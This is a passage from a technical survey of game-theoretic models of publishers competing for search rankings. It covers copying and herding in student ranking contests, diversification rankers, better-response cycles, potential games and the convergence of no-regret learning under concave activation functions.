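The contest differed from the model in several ways. LambdaMART is not single-peaked, as Raifer and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that publishers who know nothing about the ranking may still act as if it were. That is reasonable, but it makes the single peak a guess about what students believed. The students also had little reason to take the smallest steps, since the contest did not penalize edits and its ranking rule rewarded moving away from the example text. They were competing for exam credit,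 so a failed experiment hurt them much less than it would hurt a shop that depends on its page for income. The rules also put exact duplicates at the bottom of the ranking but allowed partial copying, which favoured texts close to the winner but not identical to it.

A publisher who doesn't use minmax regret also has good reason to approach the winner. If the ranking is single-peaked and a document to the left of the winner's would beat it, every document between the two would also beat it. So a loser who expects the winner's document to stay the same, and who only wants to overtake it from the left, should place her document right next to it. This is a larger move than the smallest step, which the equilibrium prescribes.

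Or students may have copied the top text just because it was at the top. They may also have converged without copying, if each discovered separately what the ranker rewarded. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, separated copying from independent discovery by placing their own texts at the top of the rankings, regardless of the scores those texts deserved. They ran five-round competitions with 100 students, using 30 of the queries from 2017. Each competition had two students, and texts from the earlier contest filled the remaining places without the students' knowledge.

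For the query "barbados", where the user wants the island's history, one planted text was about pirates. In competitions with irrelevant texts like this at the top, the students' own texts became much less relevant. Planted texts of about 30 words, compared with 133 in the examples, led students to shorten theirs for four rounds. Other planted texts avoided the query's words altogether, for instance by calling Barbados "Bimshire", and students responded by removing query words from their own texts. Independent discovery of what the ranker rewarded cannot explain this, because the ranker did reward query words and the students knew that search engines look for them.

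Goren and colleagues explain the results as herding, which economists had already studied. In herding, people who know little follow what seems to have worked for others, and the whole group can settle on a poor choice. In the last round or two, however, the students put some query words back, and in the last round the shortened texts grew slightly longer, presumably because copying had not worked. Copying at first and correcting later is compatible with some kind of learning from results, including the kind that reduces external regret, but it is not evidence for minmax regret in particular. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) note in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* that language-model agents also copy winners.

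### What copying does to variety

When publishers copy the winner, a user who reads past the first result finds similar documents. Goren and colleagues also planted texts about one part of a topic, such as the flag of Barbados, and the students' texts shifted towards that part. If enough publishers wrote about the flag instead, someone looking for things to do on the island would find less. With a single information need, users' welfare as defined earlier does not include this loss, because it counts only the first document the user sees.

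One remedy is to remove the advantage of copying. Mordo and colleagues ran two versions of their competition. One ranked texts by relevance alone, and the other also lowered a text's score if it resembled the texts ranked above it. Nobody told the students there were two versions.

The average similarity between texts in the same ranking, measured by the words they shared, was 0.74 under relevance alone and 0.61 with the penalty. The top two texts also grew more alike over the rounds under relevance alone, but much less so with the penalty. The penalty did not significantly change how well the ranking put relevant texts first.

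Their theory suggests why this works. A publisher who cannot write the best document eventually gives up on first place and aims for second, which requires a document unlike the winner's. The observed changes in rank are consistent with a penalty for resemblance. When documents were ranked by relevance alone, a leader who lost first place usually fell to second, and fell to third in only 3% of all cases. With the penalty, leaders fell to third more often (23% of cases) than to second (11%), probably because their documents resembled the ones that had just replaced them.

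However, increasing variety can reduce stability. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* examines two established ways of ranking for variety, in games where publishers know the ranking function and a query has several aspects, such as price and colour for "iphone". One of them, xQuAD, favours documents that cover aspects neglected by the documents ranked above them. If the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average, every publisher does best by publishing the document at that average, whatever her rivals do. They all publish the same document, so the result is stable but has no variety.

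xMMR rewards a document for differing from those ranked above it. A copy of a higher-ranked document earns nothing, so no two documents are the same in any equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists with two publishers but may not with three, as the paper shows using an example with only two equally likely aspects, at 0 and 0.1. The paper also gives a general method for building ranking functions that always have an equilibrium. Applying this method to xMMR yields equilibria with different documents, but applying it to xQuAD still leaves every publisher with the same document when the aspects are symmetric.

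### One document for several queries

In all these student competitions, each text competed for a single query. For *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and colleagues had 84 students write texts that each competed for three queries on the same topic, over ten rounds and 30 topics. The losers' texts still became more like the winners'. But unlike in 2017, the winners' texts kept changing too. A student who led on one query could still be losing on the other two, so she had a reason to keep editing.

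When the ranker was LambdaMART, at least 65% of the texts that won any query won all three, compared with fewer than 9% when it was BERT, a neural language model used here to score texts against queries. Competing for several queries also seems to have widened the content. The texts' vocabulary became more varied over the rounds, whereas in 2017 it had become more repetitive.

In half of the competitions, students could use generative AI tools, and their texts were less similar to the previous round's texts than those of students without such tools. They still looked at the winners, though, since 24 of the 44 prompts that the researchers collected included at least one winning text from the previous round.

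Nachimovsky and colleagues connect the restless winners to the game described earlier, in which each publisher divides a total emphasis of at most 1 among several queries and there may be no equilibrium. Let p be the emphasis that scores highest for a query. With n publishers and m queries, and more queries than publishers, an equilibrium exists exactly when

p ≤ 1/⌈2m/n − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If there are at least as many publishers as queries, an equilibrium always exists. The student competitions had five participants and three queries, so by this result an equilibrium would have existed if the rankers had been single-peaked. A missing equilibrium is therefore a poor explanation for the restlessness of the winners.

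A better explanation may be that publishers can fail to reach an equilibrium that does exist. Nachimovsky and colleagues give an example with two publishers, three queries and p = 1/2, in which the publishers take turns to make the best reply to each other:

| Step | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Queries won by whoever just moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | – |
| Publisher 2 moves | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 3 |
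| Publisher 1 moves | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 |
| Publisher 2 moves | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.3) | 2 |

The final pair of documents is the starting pair with the two publishers swapped and the order of the queries reversed, so the same moves can repeat forever. If both publishers chose (0.5, 0.5, 0), neither could gain by changing, but they may never reach that pair by playing best replies from this starting point.

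## Why ranking by relevance alone can keep publishers moving

The two publishers who kept replying to each other without reaching an equilibrium were following better-response dynamics. In this process, one publisher at a time changes her document in a way that raises her payoff, while the others leave theirs unchanged. The process stops if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, or an ε-equilibrium if publishers ignore gains of ε or less.

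In better-response dynamics, publishers edit their documents one at a time, in any order. Each edit must improve the publisher's result against rivals' current documents, regardless of earlier rounds, but it need not be the best edit available. No-regret learners can all change their documents in the same round. They can also publish something they expect to do badly in order to explore, as long as they do well over all rounds compared with the best fixed document.

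Madmon and colleagues chose this process for their 2023 paper because it requires few assumptions. They argue that if every sequence of improving edits ends in an equilibrium, then the sequence real publishers follow will too. That goes a little too far, because the students in the ranking contests didn't follow such a sequence. They all revised at once, and some removed query words that the ranker rewarded.

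### Two publishers under winner-takes-all ranking

The two publishers are on a line again, with both initial documents at 0, the information need at 1, squared distance and winner-takes-all ranking. λ is now 0.6, and each publisher chooses among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A publisher who wins all the exposure with document x earns 1 − 0.6x².

| Move | Documents (x_1, x_2) | Payoff of publisher 1 | Payoff of publisher 2 | Users' welfare | Publishers' welfare |
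|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Publisher 1 | (0.25, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Publisher 2 | (0.25, 0.5) | −0.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Publisher 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.66 | −0.15 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Publisher 2 | (0.75, 1) | −0.34 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Publisher 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Publisher 2 | (0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

Every move in the table is the best one available. The publishers take turns overtaking each other in relevance until publisher 2's document matches the need. Publisher 1 could tie with her there, but half the exposure is worth 0.5 and the penalty is 0.6, so publisher 1 returns to 0. Publisher 2 can then win with a less relevant document, so she moves down to 0.25. The documents are now the same as after the first move, but with the publishers swapped, so the cycle repeats.

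If publishers could choose from more finely spaced documents, the climb would be longer, but the cycle would continue. When λ is above 1, the climb stops before reaching the need, at the point where the penalty equals the value of winning the whole audience (about 0.71 for λ = 2).

The cycle also shows that better responses can be far from no-regret learning. If each move takes one round, a publisher earns an average of 0.275 a round over the ten-move cycle. Had she kept her page at 0.75 throughout, she would have averaged 0.3625 against the same rival documents. Her regret therefore grows by an average of almost 0.09 a round, even though each of her edits was the best reply at the time. A no-regret learner could not repeat this cycle forever, although she might keep moving in some other pattern.

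### Why there is nowhere to stop

Allowing every document between 0 and 1 does not help, because the game has no equilibrium when λ is above 1/2. Madmon and colleagues' proof rules out the possibilities one at a time, and in this example it is short:

1. Suppose one publisher wins alone. Her document must be closer to the need than her rival's, so it is somewhere above 0. She can move back slightly towards 0, still win, and reduce her penalty.
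2. Suppose the two tie at a document short of the need. Either can move a tiny distance closer and take all the exposure instead of half, for almost no extra penalty.
3. Suppose they tie exactly at the need. Each earns 1/2 − λ, which is negative, so either would do better by returning to 0.

Only the third step depends on the size of λ. If λ is 1/2 or less, two publishers at the need have no reason to leave, and the game has an equilibrium that gives users exactly what they want. In the five-document version, the climb would end there.

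### Authors who choose among topics do settle

The same ranking principle gives the opposite result in an earlier model. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018), each author writes on one topic from a finite list. A share D(k) of all queries is about topic k, and each author has a fixed quality on each topic. The search engine shows the best document on the topic, breaking ties at random, and an author's payoff is the share of queries for which her document is shown.

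In their example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of queries. Author 1's qualities on them are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and author 2's are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If both write on the second topic, they tie and each gets an exposure of 0.15. Author 2 then moves to the first topic and gets 0.5, which leaves author 1 with 0.3. Neither can then gain exposure by switching topics. If authors instead care about clicks, which are exposure times quality in the model, author 1 also moves to the third topic, because it gives her 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the second.

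Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that every sequence of better responses in this model ends in an equilibrium. There are only finitely many ways to assign authors to topics, so a sequence that never ended would have to contain a cycle. For authors who want exposure, the proof rules out cycles as follows:

1. The best quality on each topic stays the same throughout a cycle. On the most popular topic, an author who is the only one with the best quality earns the whole of D(1). No other topic offers more, so she stays, and the best quality there can never fall. In a cycle it must return to its starting value, so it can't rise either. The same argument then works for the next most popular topic, and so on down the list.
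2. Anyone who moves therefore joins a tie for first place. Let W_k be the smallest number of authors sharing first place on topic k during the cycle. An author who joins them earns at most D(k)/(W_k + 1).
3. For the number to return to W_k, an author must at some point leave a group of W_k + 1. She was earning D(k)/(W_k + 1) and must earn more on her new topic. The same reasoning applies to the topic she joins, so these values would have to keep increasing forever, which is impossible with a finite list of topics.

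How long this takes is an open question in general. When there are as many authors as topics and no two qualities or demands are equal, authors who take turns making best replies need a number of moves that grows at most with the square of the number of authors.

This model differs from the publishers' game in the first step of the proof. When an author wins a topic alone, her payoff doesn't depend on how far ahead she is, so she has no reason to leave after a rival gives up. In the publishers' game, a publisher who wins alone still incurs a penalty for relevance she no longer needs, so she retreats. Fixed qualities matter too, because an author who is losing cannot overtake the leader with a slightly better document. The finite list doesn't explain the difference, since the publishers in the table had only five documents and still cycled.

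The topics model therefore fits a blogger choosing what to write about better than a shop adjusting the page for a product it has to sell. The result that publishers settle down under relevance ranking gives little reason to expect that such shops will.

### A settled state can still be a bad one

Even when publishers settle, their documents may produce less welfare than is achievable. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* measures this loss by the price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. In the paper's model, publishers choose topics, and each is assumed to earn exactly what users gain from her document.

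The 2017 analysis finds that when two publishers write equally well on every topic, ranking by relevance keeps the price of anarchy at 1.5 or below, and no other rule can guarantee a lower value. In the worst case, two thirds of queries are about one topic and one third are about another. Both publishers write about the first topic and earn 1/3 each, and neither would gain by switching. A third of users find nothing, whereas all would be served if the publishers covered one topic each, so the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5.

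Relevance ranking is no longer the best rule when publishers differ in skill. Suppose publisher A can provide users with 0.51 of value on topic 1 or 0.50 on topic 2, while B can provide 0.50 on topic 1 but only 0.01 on topic 2. A chooses topic 1, where she beats B, and B is left with topic 2. Together they provide 0.52. If they swapped topics, they would provide 1.00, so the price of anarchy is 1.92. Under relevance ranking, it can be arbitrarily close to 2.

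The proposed remedy is a coin toss between two documents on the same topic when they are close in quality. If the rule treats 0.51 and 0.50 as close, A can expect only 0.255 when she competes with B on topic 1, so she moves to topic 2 and users get the full 1.00. The entire benefit comes from how publishers respond to the coin toss. With two publishers, this rule keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683. No rule based only on documents' quality on the topic of the query can guarantee less than 1.5.

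A platform could also add documents of its own. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) proves that, in a game of this general kind, the platform can guarantee an equilibrium by at most doubling the number of documents. Best replies then always converge, and the result maximises welfare.

### A ranking rule that always converges

For the publishers' game, Madmon and colleagues look for ranking functions that produce a potential game. This is a game with a single function φ of everybody's documents that changes by exactly as much as the mover's payoff whenever one publisher changes her document:

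φ(y, x_−i) − φ(x) = u_i(y, x_−i) − u_i(x)

Every better response then increases φ, so no sequence of better responses can return to where it began. If each step increases φ by more than ε and φ has a highest value, the process must stop. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved this for potential games in 1996.

Linear relative-relevance ranking has this property. A publisher's relative relevance is the average distance of her rivals' documents from the need, minus the distance of her own:

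ν_i(x) = (1/(n−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} d(x_j, x*) − d(x_i, x*)

Her exposure is a linear function of it:

r_i(x; x*) = 1/n + a · ν_i(x)

The values of ν_i add up to 0, so the exposures add up to 1. The slope a must be positive and no larger than 1/n, since a steeper rule could give a publisher negative exposure.

If a publisher changes her document, the rivals' average stays the same, so her payoff changes only through −a · d(x_i, x*) − λ · d(x_i, x_i^0). Adding up this expression over all publishers gives the potential. In the example with λ = 0.6 and a = 1/2, the potential is −1 when both documents are at 0 and never exceeds −0.545. If publishers ignore gains of 0.01 or less, each edit raises the potential by more than 0.01, so they stop after at most 45 edits, in whatever order they move.

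The best document under this rule doesn't depend on what anyone else publishes. With squared distance and a = 1/n, it is a weighted average of the need and her initial document:

x_i = (x* + λn · x_i^0) / (1 + λn)

In the example, both publishers go to 1/2.2, or about 0.45. They don't need to watch each other or even know they have rivals, so the result also holds if both edit at the same time.

Publishers also lose much of their incentive to compete. With ten publishers, the slope can be at most 0.1, so moving all the way to the need raises a publisher's exposure by only a tenth of the audience. Each publisher in the example would then move only to 1/7, and users' welfare would fall from 0.70 to 0.27. Madmon and colleagues prove that only a linear function of relative relevance keeps the exposures adding up to 1 in every game, which rules out a steeper curve.

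The formula also depends on using squared distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, every publisher moves her document all the way to the need if λn is below 1 and keeps her initial document if λn is above 1. A small change in λ, or one additional publisher, can then change the result for users from the best possible to the worst.

### Softmax ranking

Softmax ranking is a smoothed version of winner-takes-all:

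r_i(x; x*) = exp(−β · d(x_i, x*)) / Σ_j exp(−β · d(x_j, x*))

This rule is a proportional ranking function with the activation function g(t) = exp(−βt). The parameter β controls how strongly the rule favours the closest document. When β is near 0, all publishers get about the same exposure, and as β grows, the rule approaches winner-takes-all.

In the running example with two publishers and λ = 0.6, the only possible equilibrium has both publishers at β/(β + 2.4). The table compares the results for some values of β with those under the other two rules.

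| Ranking | Document of each publisher | Users' welfare | Publishers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all, average over the cycle | keeps changing | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Linear, a = 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Raising β benefits users and hurts publishers until β reaches about 25. Above that, the two publishers would have to sit so close to the need that each would rather go back to 0, so the game has no equilibrium, just as under winner-takes-all.

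Softmax does not produce a potential game, and neither does any other proportional rule except the one that always divides exposure equally. In a potential game, each publisher's move must have the same effect on the other's incentive to move. Under a proportional rule with two publishers, these effects are equal in size but opposite in direction. When the publisher who is behind moves closer to the need, the leader has more to gain from moving closer too, but when the leader moves closer, the one behind has less to gain from doing so and more reason to move back towards her initial document.

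Madmon and colleagues found a cycle of this kind with two publishers, two dimensions, λ = 1 and β = 5. The trailing publisher moves back by about 0.016, the leader eases back by the same distance, and then the trailing publisher returns, followed by the leader. With distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no move raises a payoff by as much as 0.00003. The cycle shows that softmax does not guarantee convergence in general, but a publisher who had to pay even 0.00003 per edit would not take part in it. In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026), Dekel, Madmon and colleagues find that neither softmax nor winner-takes-all guarantees convergence when publishers compete for citations in generated answers.

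### What the simulations found

To see what usually happens, Madmon and colleagues simulated two publishers in two dimensions, with the need and the initial documents drawn at random. Publishers could move in one of eight directions, by one of eleven distances between 1/64 and 1. At each step, the program randomly picked a publisher who could gain more than one millionth by moving, and she made her best available move. A run ended when nobody could gain that much or after 1,000 steps. For runs that never settled, they averaged welfare over the last 900 steps. They did 500 runs for each value of λ, which ranged from 0 to 1.

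Under the linear rule and softmax, every run converged, usually within a few steps. Under winner-takes-all, most runs never converged. They followed the climb and retreat in the example, with some variation because the order of moves was random. A minority stopped immediately because the trailing publisher could not overtake the leader in a single move.

The welfare results follow the same pattern as the table. Winner-takes-all gave users more welfare than the linear rule or softmax with β = 1, but less than softmax with β = 5 or 10. In each winner-takes-all cycle, users' welfare came close to 1, then dropped sharply when the publishers retreated. Softmax with a high β did not reach such peaks in the long run. It avoided the drops, but left publishers worse off.

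These results depend on restricting publishers to fixed steps. In the continuous game, two publishers both exactly at the need are in equilibrium whenever λ · d(x_i^0, x*) is at most 1/2 for each of them. This is always true for λ up to 1/2, and with points drawn uniformly from the square it is true about 95% of the time at λ = 1. So most of the simulated games had an equilibrium that was perfect for users, but the publishers missed it because their fixed steps almost never landed exactly on the need. The cycling may still be realistic, since real publishers could hardly match a need exactly either. Publishers might stop moving if the search engine treated nearly equal documents as tied, but the simulations did not test this.

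In runs with λ = 1/2 and β = 20, softmax left users better off than winner-takes-all when there were few publishers, but winner-takes-all caught up as their number grew. The linear rule became worse for users with more publishers, as its limited slope would suggest. Correlating the starting points or adding a few dimensions changed little.

### Instability when the ranking rewards variety

An equilibrium can fail to exist even without a penalty for editing. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, publishers have no initial documents, and those in lower positions in the ranking also earn something. How much a publisher earns depends on the documents ranked above its own, and this dependence is enough to prevent an equilibrium in some cases.

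xQuAD, the method that favours neglected aspects of a query, may produce no equilibrium when the aspects are not symmetric. In the paper's example, three publishers compete over two aspects, one at 0 that interests 75% of users and one at 1 that interests the rest. xQuAD weights a document's overall relevance and its coverage of neglected aspects equally, but a publisher's payoff depends only on coverage, so the ranking rewards something slightly different from what the publishers want.

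The paper's remedy, utility-induced ranking, removes this mismatch. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each position it scores a document by the payoff its publisher would earn there. Ties go to the publisher who comes first in a fixed order. Letting publishers choose in that order, each picking her best document given the earlier choices, then produces an equilibrium. No publisher can displace those above her, because they already have the highest possible scores for their positions.

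In the example, three times as many users want the aspect at 0 as want the one at 1. The first publisher chooses 0.25, the average of the two aspects weighted by demand. Her document is at a squared distance of 0.0625 from the first aspect and 0.5625 from the second, so the second is nine times as neglected. Once demand is included, the second aspect has three times the weight of the first, and the next publisher chooses 0.75. That reverses the weights, so the third publisher returns to 0.25. The result is stable and covers both groups of users, though two of the three documents are identical.

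Such duplicates seem to be rare when there are more aspects. The researchers computed the equilibrium for 1,000 random sets of aspects at each combination of settings, and in 99% of cases all the documents were different. They also ran better-response simulations for the adjusted versions of both xQuAD and xMMR, with two to ten publishers and the same step sizes as Madmon and colleagues, and every run converged.

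## Which ranking functions let no-regret publishers settle

No-regret learning may not converge even when better-response dynamics do. For proportional ranking functions, Madmon and colleagues found that if the activation function is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, the publishers' average documents approach a Nash equilibrium, whichever no-regret methods they use.

### Three families of activation functions

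Proportional ranking functions divide exposure in proportion to the scores g(t) of documents at distance t from the information need. The activation function g must be positive, strictly decreasing and smooth enough to have a second derivative. Madmon and colleagues compare three families:

- linear: g(t) = b − t, with b > 1
- root: g(t) = (1 − t)^a, with a between 0 and 1
- logarithmic: g(t) = ln(c − t), with c > 2

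The linear function falls at a constant rate. The other two fall slowly near the information need and faster further away, so all three are concave. The root function does not meet the required conditions at t = 1, where its score is 0 and its slope is infinite. Raising b or c, or lowering a, brings the publishers' shares closer together.

Suppose one document is at distance 0.2 from the need and its only rival is at distance 0.6. The table includes softmax, whose activation function exp(−βt) is not concave, for comparison.

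| Activation function | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.6 | Exposure of the closer document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, b just above 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 66.7% |
| Linear, b = 2 | 1.800 | 1.400 | 56.3% |
| Root, a = 1/2 | 0.894 | 0.632 | 58.6% |
| Logarithmic, c just above 2 | 0.588 | 0.336 | 63.6% |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 98.2% |

No concave activation function could give the closer document more than two thirds here. A concave function that is still positive at distance 1 cannot fall too steeply before that, and for any distances s < t it must satisfy

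g(t) / g(s) ≥ (1 − t) / (1 − s)

This limit is severe when there are many publishers. If one document matches the need exactly and nine rivals are at distance 0.1, the exact match gets at most 11% of the exposure, while an equal split would give it 10%. Concavity therefore rules out anything close to winner-takes-all ranking.

### Concave and socially concave games

A game is concave if each publisher's payoff is concave in her own document while the rivals' documents stay fixed. In symbols, for any two documents y and z and any θ between 0 and 1,

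u_i(θy + (1 − θ)z, x_−i) ≥ θ · u_i(y, x_−i) + (1 − θ) · u_i(z, x_−i)

So a weighted average of two documents always earns at least the same weighted average of what the two would earn. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that every concave game has a Nash equilibrium if the players' options form a closed, bounded and convex set, as the documents in [0,1]^k do. His theorem does not guarantee that learners will find an equilibrium.

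Eyal Even-Dar, Yishay Mansour and Uri Nadav showed in 2009 that learners do find one, on average, in a narrower class of games. A game is socially concave if it meets two requirements:

- There are positive weights α_i, adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of payoffs Σ α_i · u_i(x) is concave in everybody's documents together.
- Each payoff u_i(x_i, x_−i) is convex in the rivals' documents x_−i while x_i stays fixed.

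Convexity in the rivals' documents means that a publisher earns at least as much, on average, against rivals who vary as against rivals who always publish their average document. In the earlier game on a line, with g(t) = 2 − t, squared distance and the need at 1, a publisher at 0.25 gets 0.590 of the exposure against a rival at 0 and 0.451 against a rival at 0.5, which averages 0.520. Against a rival who always publishes 0.25, she gets 0.5.

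Every socially concave game is also concave. To see this, write publisher i's weighted payoff as the weighted sum of all payoffs minus everybody else's share of it:

α_i · u_i = Σ_j α_j · u_j − Σ_{j≠i} α_j · u_j

When only x_i varies, the full sum is concave and each rival's payoff is convex, so subtracting the rivals' payoffs from the sum leaves a concave function of x_i.

In the publishers' game, the requirement on the weighted sum holds for any ranking function. Exposure adds up to 1, so with equal weights of 1/n the sum is

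1/n − (1/n) · Σ λ_i · d(x_i, x_i^0)

which is concave as long as distance is convex. The only thing left to check is whether each publisher's exposure is convex in her rivals' documents. Linear relative-relevance ranking passes this test as well, because a publisher's exposure under it rises in proportion to her rivals' average distance from the need. It therefore suits both better-response publishers and no-regret ones.

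### Why average play approaches an equilibrium

Let x̂_i be the average of all the documents that publisher i has published over T rounds, and ū_i her average payoff per round. Let b_i be her best reply to rivals who publish their own average documents. With equal weights, the theorem of Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav takes three inequalities:

1. By the definition of regret, publisher i earned at least what b_i would have earned, minus her average regret: ū_i ≥ (1/T) · Σ_t u_i(b_i, x_−i(t)) − Reg_i(T)/T.
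2. Since payoffs are convex in rivals' documents, b_i would have earned at least as much against the rivals' actual documents as against their averages: (1/T) · Σ_t u_i(b_i, x_−i(t)) ≥ u_i(b_i, x̂_−i).
3. Since the sum of payoffs is concave, the publishers together earn at least as much at their average documents as they actually earned per round: Σ_i u_i(x̂) ≥ Σ_i ū_i.

Adding up the first two over all publishers and combining the result with the third gives

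Σ_i [u_i(b_i, x̂_−i) − u_i(x̂)] ≤ Σ_j Reg_j(T) / T

Each bracket is what publisher i could gain by abandoning her average document for her best reply. No bracket can be negative, so none can exceed the right-hand side. The average documents are therefore an ε-equilibrium with

ε = Σ_j Reg_j(T) / T

If every player's average regret goes to zero, so does ε. With unequal weights, each regret in the sum is multiplied by its weight α_j, and the total is divided by the smallest weight. Nadav, whose doctoral thesis gives the full proof, also shows that each player's average payoff approaches her payoff at the average documents.

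In the three-round example from earlier, the publisher published 0, 0 and 0.5 and her rival published 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their regrets were 0.159 and 0.150, so ε is (0.159 + 0.150)/3, or 0.103. Their average documents are 0.167 and 0.333. If both published these, the publisher could gain 0.007 by changing hers, and the rival could gain 0.005 by changing the other. Both gains are far below ε, so the bound holds. In the game's equilibrium, both publishers publish 0.257.

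The inequality also implies that the publishers' regrets in a socially concave game can never add up to less than zero, because its left-hand side is never negative. A single publisher who adapts cleverly can still have negative regret.

How quickly ε falls depends on the learning method. The simplest method is gradient ascent, in which a publisher moves her document a small step in the direction that increases her payoff fastest. If the step takes the document outside the allowed space, she moves it to the nearest allowed point. Hoefer (2019) proves in the lecture slides *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* that a suitable step size keeps regret below Δ · G · √T, where Δ is the greatest distance between two documents and G is the steepest slope of the payoff. In the game on a line, both are 1. With two publishers, ε is therefore at most 2/√T, which is 0.1 after 400 rounds and 0.01 after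 40,000.

Learning can be much faster than this in practice. Hoefer runs the method on a game in which three users bid for a network link and each gets a share equal to her bid divided by the sum of the bids. The bids act much like scores under proportional ranking. By the tenth round, every bid is within 0.001 of its final value.

However, the theorem applies only to publishers with low regret, and reacting sensibly to rivals doesn't guarantee low regret. In one of Nadav's examples, several drivers repeatedly choose how to split their traffic between two identical roads, where each road's delay equals the traffic on it. If three drivers all start on the same road, each driver's best reply is to switch entirely to the empty one, so they all switch and end up together again. Over time, each driver's average split is half and half, which is the equilibrium, but each has a delay of 3 every day,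 compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. Any one driver could have had an average delay of 1.5 by splitting her traffic evenly every day, so her regret grows by 1.5 a day.

### Which activation functions qualify

Madmon and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent for a proportional ranking function: its activation function is concave, every publishers' game that uses it is concave, and every such game is socially concave.

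Start from a concave g. As a rival moves her document in a straight line, her distance from the need is a convex function of her position. Applying a decreasing concave function to a convex one gives a concave one, so her score is concave in her document. The total score of all rivals, h, is then concave too. If publisher i's own score is C, her exposure is

r_i = C / (C + h)

This expression is decreasing and convex in h, and a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. Her exposure is therefore convex in her rivals' documents, and it remains convex when averaged over several information needs. The games are thus socially concave, which implies that they are also concave.

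It remains to show that if g is not concave, some game with that ranking is not concave either. Suppose that g bends upwards at some distance â, so that g''(â) > 0. Madmon and colleagues construct a game in one dimension, with the plain difference |a − b| as the distance, the need at 0 and all initial documents at 1. Everyone except publisher 1 publishes 0, exactly on the need. If publisher 1 publishes x, her payoff is

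f(x) = g(x) / (C + g(x)) − λ(1 − x), where C = (n − 1) · g(0)

and its second derivative is

f''(x) = C / (C + g(x))³ · [g''(x) · (C + g(x)) − 2g'(x)²]

At â, the bracket is positive if C is large enough, and it is always large enough when

n > 1 + 2g'(â)² / (g''(â) · g(0))

Publisher 1's payoff then bends upwards at â, so the game is not concave. The reason is that with many rivals, her own score hardly affects the total. Her exposure is then almost proportional to her score and has the same bends as g. (The outline in the main text of the paper leaves the rivals at their initial documents instead. That also works, but it can take more publishers, because C is then only (n − 1) · g(1).)

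Together with the 2009 theorem, this means a platform can guarantee convergence on average by choosing a concave activation function. Madmon and colleagues add that the equilibrium is unique if distance is strictly convex, as squared distance is. They derive this from strict concavity in each publisher's own document, which does not guarantee uniqueness in general. For example, if two people each lose the squared difference between their choices, each payoff is strictly concave in that person's own choice, yet every pair of matching choices is an equilibrium. The publishers' equilibrium is unique because the sum of their payoffs is also strictly concave, which Nadav shows is sufficient in a socially concave game.

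### What goes wrong with softmax

The softmax activation function exp(−βt) breaks concavity even with only two publishers. If the rival matches the need exactly, a publisher at distance t gets an exposure of 1/(1 + exp(βt)), which is convex at every positive distance for any β.

With β = 5 and λ = 0.4, her payoff in the same game is 0.100 if she matches the need, −0.124 if she goes halfway and 0.007 if she keeps her initial document. A publisher who learns by following the slope of her payoff and starts at her initial document will stay there, because a small move towards the need lowers her payoff. Her regret grows by 0.093 a round while her rival stays put.

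Something similar seems to happen in larger games. When Madmon and colleagues ran their learning algorithm under softmax, the documents stopped moving, but in many cases regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, especially for high β. In those cases, the documents had stopped at a point that was not an equilibrium. The algorithm guarantees low regret only in concave games, so these runs cannot show what publishers with low regret would do under softmax.

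There may be no good general method for such games. Non-concave games have *first-order equilibria*, in which no player can gain at the first order from a small move. But *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) notes that even approximate versions are PPAD-hard to compute. An efficient method for finding them would therefore also find Nash equilibria efficiently in general, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

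The equivalence covers all convex distances at once, and the game that breaks concavity uses the plain difference, so softmax is not ruled out for every distance. If a platform ranks by squared distance, the proof requires only that the score be concave in the document's position, which is true of softmax for any β up to 1/2. Rankings with such low β favor closer documents only weakly. With two publishers and β = 1/2, a perfect document gets 62% of the exposure against a rival as far away as possible. The theorem provides no guarantee for the higher values of β that make softmax attractive to users, although in the earlier example with λ = 0.6 an equilibrium existed for β as high as about 25.

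### Average documents and actual documents

The theorem applies to the average of all the pages a publisher has published, but users see only the current page, which may keep changing.

Nadav gives an example with two drivers, Alice and Bob, and the same two roads. Alice takes one road on odd days and the other on even days, and Bob does the opposite. If either departs from this pattern, the other switches to a standard no-regret algorithm, so each has a no-regret method against any opponent. Neither departs, and each incurs a cost of 1 a day. No fixed split of her traffic would have given Alice a lower cost, so she has no regret. Their averages are at the equilibrium, but they keep swapping roads every day.

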